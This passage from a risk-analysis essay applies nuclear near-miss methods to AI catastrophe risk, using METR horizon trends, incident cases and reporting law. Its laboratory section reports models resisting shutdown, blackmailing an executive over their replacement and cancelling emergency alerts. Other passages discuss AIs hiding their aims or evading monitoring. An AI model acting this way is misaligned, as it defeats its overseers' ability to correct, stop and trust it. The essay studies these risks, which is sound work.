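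The ratio between past and future exposure is more useful because it does not require a prior. Someone who thinks AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe up to now, and who accepts the assumptions behind the 3.6-month row, should put the chance of one in the next year at 8.7%, or at 2.3% with the seven-month doubling time. An optimist who thinks the past risk was one in a million can accept the same ratio and still expect the next year to be very safe.

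### Whether the horizon measures danger

The calculation depends on how fast horizons grow, not on how long they are now, which is much less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done, while one plausible kind of error in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, next year's exposure would be between 7 and 12 times the past total.

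The right doubling time is less clear. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, so the seven-month figure includes an earlier period of slower growth. But faster growth on METR's tasks may not mean equally fast growth in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would cancel out of the exposure ratio, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If danger depends on what AI can do in messy real work, the coming year may resemble the past more than the 3.6-month row suggests.

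The word "proportional" raises a deeper problem. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. He adds that benchmarks can usually rank models, but a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in ability, or vice versa. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar problem in METR's data. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though each is a tenfold increase.

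Small changes in the assumption have large effects. If danger grew with the square root of the horizon, next year's exposure would be only about twice the past total. If it grew with the square of the horizon, next year's exposure would be about 100 times the past total. Nobody has data that would settle which assumption is right. Still, the example shows that a clean record can represent very little exposure, which a count of years doesn't reveal.

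### Warnings at every dose

If danger rises with capability, sensible people will warn about it before it arrives, and their early warnings will look foolish. Scott Alexander defends such people in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with the example of a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

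Alexander saw the same pattern in the dispute over SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for AI models somewhat larger than any then in existence. In his account, critics said that safety advocates had already worried about models trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, that both had turned out to be harmless, and that there was therefore no reason to listen to them about 10²⁵. He answered that "this may be the dangerous one" is not a failed prediction when the danger has to come at some point and nobody knows where.

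The patient is not entirely wrong, however. Suppose the doctor thinks there are ten possible steps up in dose, with a 9% chance that each is the first fatal one and a 10% chance that all ten are safe. As the patient survives, the doctor's estimates change like this:

| Safe steps so far | Chance that no step is fatal | Chance that the next step is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% |
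| 8 | 36% | 32% |
| 9 | 53% | 47% |

Each safe step raises both the probability that the drug is harmless at every dose and the probability that the next dose is fatal. The second rises because fewer doses remain that could be the fatal one. If the patient survived all ten steps, even a doctor who started out this worried would have to admit that the drug was safe over the whole range. AI has no agreed last step, so someone who always places the dangerous threshold just beyond the latest model will never have to give up the belief that it exists.

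Alexander says his argument applies only where the danger must rise at some point, as it does when someone takes more of a drug or an old man gets older. His counterexample is Penny Panic, an imaginary pundit who announces before every election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so people should trust her less each time the Republicans win and no dictatorship follows.

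How much less you should trust Penny depends on the odds she gave. Suppose you put the chance of a dictatorship at 0.00001% per term, she put it at 90%, and you trusted her as much as yourself, so you settled on 45%. Alexander calculates that after three safe elections, your estimate should fall to 0.09%. If she had said 2%, the same elections would hardly have damaged her credibility, just as three trials of the imaginary machine left the odds at 51.5% to 48.5%.

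Critics of AI warnings can fairly say, in some cases, that harmless models count against the person who gave the warning. If one person put the chance of catastrophe at 50% for each of three new model sizes, and another put it at zero, an undecided listener's trust in the first person should fall from 50% to 11% after all three models prove harmless. To make this criticism, critics have to say who gave the warning, for which models, and at what odds. A law that requires testing implies only that the danger is high enough to justify a test.

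Whether AI is more like the drug or Penny is also debatable. Alexander's premise is that AI must eventually become powerful. He thought it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in 2500, and in April 2026 Anthropic was already restricting a model because it was too good at hacking. But a powerful AI need not cause a catastrophe, because what it does also depends on its goals and on the people who control it, whereas every drug is toxic at a high enough dose. The drug example shows that the safety of small models is weak evidence about the safety of large ones, but it doesn't show that some model size must be fatal.

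### Why danger might fall as capability rises

This is where the optimist has the most to work with. The danger from a system depends on two things:

danger = harm the system could do × chance that it would do it

The exposure calculation let the harm that AI could do grow but kept the chance that it would do it constant. Alignment, the match between what an AI tries to do and what its makers intend, may improve as models become more capable. A more capable model should misunderstand its instructions less often and better foresee the harmful side effects of a plan, and companies have a commercial reason to want both. If the harm that AI could do doubled every 3.6 months but the chance that it would do it halved every three months, the total danger would fall by more than a third each year. The clean record would then come from a more dangerous period than the one ahead, and it would be much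 better evidence than five months' worth.

If the chance of harmful behavior halved only every seven months, however, the danger would still triple in a year. The reason for expecting an improvement also applies only to some kinds of failure. A system that understands people better will make fewer honest mistakes, but it may still have different aims. It could then use that understanding to behave well while anyone was watching, so the optimist can't tell from the good behavior of recent models whether they have come to share people's aims or only to understand them better. People could also use a capable AI to do harm, and perfect obedience to the user would make that danger worse.

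The optimist also argues that if danger grows gradually, small failures should come before large ones. Suppose AI causes about 100 serious but limited disasters for every catastrophe. If the record contained none of these disasters either, it would be far more informative. The upper bound on today's risk of catastrophe would fall from 44% a month to about 0.6%, and the bound on next year's risk would fall from practically 100% to 24%. That is still worryingly high, but it excludes some of the gloomiest forecasts. Whether the record is free of such disasters depends on what people have counted as an AI incident.

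Small failures also give people something to fix, as the Comet crashes did. Doctors in real drug trials rely on this when they raise the dose in steps and watch for mild symptoms. A patient who felt dizzy at 250 mg would have had a warning that Alexander's patient never got.

AI progress so far has been gradual enough to give this argument some support. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought much larger training runs might bring very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps. When each model is only a little more capable than the last, people have more chances to notice what is going wrong, although with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months they have less time to act on each chance.

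### Telling a smooth curve from a threshold

Danger could jump even while measured capability rises smoothly. METR's time horizon is an average over many tasks, so it can rise steadily even if individual abilities appear suddenly. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a catastrophe required one particular ability, the average might not show when a model acquired it.

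As a system gradually gets better at individual steps, its chance of completing a harmful plan with many steps can also rise sharply, somewhat like crossing a threshold. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A system that succeeds at each step half the time will complete the plan about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete the plan 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. If the system could recover from its mistakes, the rise would be less sharp and would show up earlier.

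Another kind of threshold could arise if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks recent evidence strongly supports the claim that AI will soon automate this research, and moderately supports the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. He wrote that AI labor had already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing power, but that such a shortage could still slow progress later. If progress does keep accelerating, a year of gradual improvement could be followed by one in which people have very little time to respond to small failures.

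A smooth curve would look more likely if researchers kept correctly predicting new models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or hide its aims. It would also look more likely if failures grew more severe roughly in step with capability, and if repairs made after one failure still worked on the next few models. Claude Mythos Preview's jump in the ability to exploit software flaws was mild evidence against a smooth curve. Evidence for a threshold would include abilities that stayed near zero for several generations and then appeared almost complete, or bad behavior that vanished from ordinary tests but turned up when researchers looked inside the model.

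Finding out how close a model is to a threshold is becoming more expensive, because once a model passes every existing test, only a harder test that it fails can show the limit of its abilities. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 set that take people eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five and had estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

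## What AI incidents and missing near-misses can show

We can find out how close AI is to causing a catastrophe by testing it or by looking for near-misses, which are events that would have become catastrophes if one or a few more things had failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied near-misses since 1979 to estimate how often accidents will damage a reactor's core, because such accidents are too rare to count directly.

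### Counting accidents that almost happened

NRC analysts start from power plants' reports of faults and pick out the precursors. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, define a precursor as an event that did not damage the core but would have done so if other things had also gone wrong. For each one, the analysts estimate the chance of core damage, given what had already failed and how reliable the remaining equipment was. Adding up these chances gives the number of accidents to expect:

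expected accidents ≈ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Dividing the result by the total number of years that all the reactors ran gives the danger per reactor-year.

In 2020, a storm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, and operators needed about 25 hours to restore it to the safety equipment. In the most likely route to core damage, both emergency diesel generators would have failed, followed by two backup cooling systems, and the operators would have been unable to restore power within 30 minutes. Counting all the routes, the NRC estimated a chance of 8 in 10,000 that the event would lead to core damage.

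In the first study of this kind, Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the most serious ones, which had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. For those eleven years, the chances add up to one accident:

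| Serious precursors, 1969–1979 | Number of events | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure, 1978 | 1 | 0.30 |
| All others | 39 | 0.30 |
| Total | 41 | 1.00 |

At Browns Ferry, in Alabama, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that controlled safety systems. At Rancho Seco, in California, faulty instruments gave operators wrong readings about the water in a steam generator, which boiled dry.

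American reactors had run for about 430 reactor-years by the end of 1979, so the estimated risk was 1 in 430, or 0.23%, per reactor-year. One such accident happened at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but the list leaves it out because it was not a near-miss.

A single accident can't confirm the method, but the near-misses would have indicated a risk of 0.23% per reactor-year even if Three Mile Island had never happened. At the usual 95% standard, 430 reactor-years without core damage would have ruled out only a risk above 0.7% per reactor-year, and people could easily have taken them as a sign that the risk was close to zero. If the NRC's estimates are right, there was about a 31% chance that none of the 41 events would damage a core, so a clean record would not have required much luck.

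In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, Minogue (1983) reports that a nuclear industry review considered the first study's accident rate thirty times too high, partly because the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, agreed that the overall rate was the least reliable result and had more confidence in the list of the worst events. Each further failure that analysts have to imagine makes the estimated rate depend less on observation.

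The analysts can also miss whole routes to an accident. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models had left out 30% of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### What the AI record lacks

The law requires American nuclear plants to report failures of their safety equipment. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that nearly all plants comply because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and could easily detect a missing report. Most of the reports turn out to be unimportant. According to Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, the plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and the first screening eliminated 141. Analysts identified ten precursors that year, including one for which no plant had filed a report.

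AI has no comparable system. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, relies mostly on news stories and public submissions. It holds more than a thousand incidents, including faked videos, frauds, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes. It counts near harm as well as harm, but failures that companies catch in time seldom become news. Nobody records how often people use AI without trouble, so a rise in incidents may only reflect wider use or more press attention. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a post on the database's blog, McGregor (2026) suggests that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents.

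Even a complete count of AI incidents would be weak evidence about the danger. Hunter lists 74 precursors to nuclear accidents from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. To find the few AI incidents that matter most, analysts would need to know the steps by which an AI could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers know most of the steps that lead to a damaged core, but AI researchers have not agreed on the steps that lead to a catastrophe.

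RAND's four requirements for an AI to cause extinction, which include control of key physical systems, could be a starting point for identifying precursors to catastrophe. An incident may be a precursor to loss of control if an AI meets one of these requirements, or to mass death through misuse if AI gives people the means to kill on a large scale. Most recorded incidents don't meet either condition.

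### Binance, PHP and companion chatbots

In late October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. American agencies blamed North Korea, which denied it. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how a software engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded an assignment containing malicious code. The attackers then used Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

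The theft was an ordinary kind of harm, though on an enormous scale. Thieves used the AI as a tool, it had no aim of its own, and the theft brought nobody closer to being able to kill large numbers of people. But Binance lost valuable time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorizations. A company could have the same problem in a loss of control, when it needed to shut out a misbehaving AI agent.

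On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit them to October 17, four days before the fixes, and says that mass activity began shortly after the fixes. According to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by October 26, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

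This comes closest, of the recent events, to a near-miss for a very large disruption. If attackers had found the flaws a month earlier, they might have taken over a substantial share of the world's websites. Most of the damage would probably have been theft and lost business. Mass death would have required many further failures, for example in hospitals and power grids. The episode is also partly good news because AI helped the defenders find the flaws, but attackers could use the same ability.

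Families have also blamed chatbots for several deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death.

Each of these deaths followed one person's conversations with a chatbot, and no single further failure would have turned it into thousands of deaths. The deaths may still be evidence about how well companies know their own products. If the lawsuits' claims are true, companies gave millions of people chatbots that behaved dangerously in long conversations with vulnerable users, and either didn't notice the problem or didn't fix it. They could also miss a more dangerous fault, or leave it unfixed.

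### Harmful behavior in the laboratory

The best candidates for precursors to loss of control come from experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the executive was dying in a server room, and most models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs.

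In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script to keep working, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The rate reached 97% in some versions of the experiment but depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

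Developers can train such behavior away, at least on a particular test. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their results on separate audits. A good score may therefore mean only that a model has learned to pass that test.

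Some researchers doubt that these experiments show much about real danger. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares them to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the animals' behavior. It calls for proper controls and clearer hypotheses. Models are also trained on many stories about scheming machines, so a model in a melodramatic scenario may just be continuing a familiar plot. Anthropic acknowledged that it had designed its scenarios to leave the models few other options, and said it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use.

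The NRC's practice suggests that test failures can be evidence of risk. In December 1977, a test at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed that neither of its emergency feedwater pumps would work properly. The plant did not need them at the time, but the NRC still estimated the added chance of core damage at 3 in 100. Its analysts could make this estimate because they had test results from the real pumps and could estimate how often a plant would need them.

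The AI experiments supply only part of the equivalent calculation:

chance of harm = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model misbehaves in it × chance that the safeguards fail

The 96% estimates the middle term for a situation that researchers designed to bring out misbehavior. If such a situation arises in one real job in a million, even a model that always resorts to blackmail will attempt it only once in a million jobs. Nobody has measured the first term, and it may grow as companies give agents more access and independence. Like the discovery of a faulty pump, the experiments reveal a weakness that could contribute to a disaster, but they are not near-misses, because no real catastrophe was one or two failures away.

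### Two explanations for an empty list

No publicly known event has brought an AI within a failure or two of causing mass death or taking permanent control. The danger may be low, or AIs may have only just gained the abilities that a near-miss requires, if they have them at all. We would expect to see no near-misses in either case, so their absence gives almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. Good behavior is also weaker evidence of safety if a system can tell when people are testing it, because it might then behave well even if it were dangerous.

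The next few years could be more informative, depending on how many near-misses become public. Suppose that low danger means one near-miss per century, while newly arrived abilities mean two a year from now on. If no near-miss appears on the record, the likelihood ratio in favor of low danger will be:

| Share of near-misses that become public | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
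| 50% | 2.7 | 20 |
| 90% | 6 | 215 |

If only 5% of near-misses were reported, three years without a report would hardly change anyone's mind, but if 90% were reported, those years would be strong evidence that this kind of danger was low. People who expect AI to be safe therefore have as much to gain from good reporting as people who fear AI.

### What companies must report

California's law, SB 53, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's law will set a limit of 72 hours.

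California recognizes four kinds of critical incident. Three require actual harm: injury or death from stolen or altered models, injury or death from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which is closer to a near-miss, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception in tests designed to bring it out, so the blackmail experiments would not count. A model that escaped its developer's control through an ordinary software error, without deceiving or injuring anyone, might not count either.

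California's reporting rule is far narrower than the nuclear rule. The NRC collects many reports of minor faults and decides for itself which ones matter, whereas a California developer mostly reports incidents that have already become serious. California also has no inspectors permanently stationed at AI companies who could notice a missing report.

A wider reporting duty would need an agreed definition of a near-miss. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which would cover many software bugs as well as the rare event that nearly killed thousands. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines how nine safety-critical industries handle reports. It identifies choices such as how far a danger must develop before it is reportable, whether people can report anonymously,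 and what happens after a report. It also considers how voluntary reporting can work alongside compulsory reporting above a threshold.

A rule could require companies to report which safeguards failed, which held, and what would probably have happened if those had failed too. Analysts could then rank AI events by how few safeguards remained, even if they could not give each event a reliable probability. Minogue thought such a ranking was the most dependable product of the NRC's work.

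### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

Many people expect AI to cause a visible but limited disaster before it causes a catastrophe, which would give everyone time to react. Nuclear history offers some support for this, since Wheatley and colleagues find that all the major accidents had forerunners. Suppose that one serious AI disaster in 50 becomes a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that the first disaster is a catastrophe is then only 2%, and on average 49 smaller disasters would come before the first catastrophe.

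This reasoning works if small and large disasters have the same causes. That is probably true of accidents and clumsy misuse. But an AI that hid its aims until it was strong enough to succeed would have no reason to make failed attempts first. Levin likewise thinks a superintelligence would be unlikely to cause a medium-sized disaster.

Suppose that 75% of the danger comes from accidents and misuse, with the odds just described, and 25% from an AI that waits. The chance that a catastrophe would come without a smaller disaster first is:

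0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 100% = 26.5%

Under these invented figures, a warning disaster is likely but far from certain, and its absence so far is only modest reassurance.

The 26.5% figure may be too pessimistic, because an AI that could wait patiently would probably be preceded by less capable ones that gave themselves away. The models that attempted blackmail in 2025 may be examples of these. If so, their attempts were a kind of warning, though researchers still disagree about whether they count as one.

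People can also miss the importance of a real event. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse without damaging the core. Eighteen months later, one stuck open at Three Mile Island, and this time the operators did not realize it until much of the core had melted. The NRC set up its precursor program in the summer of 1979.
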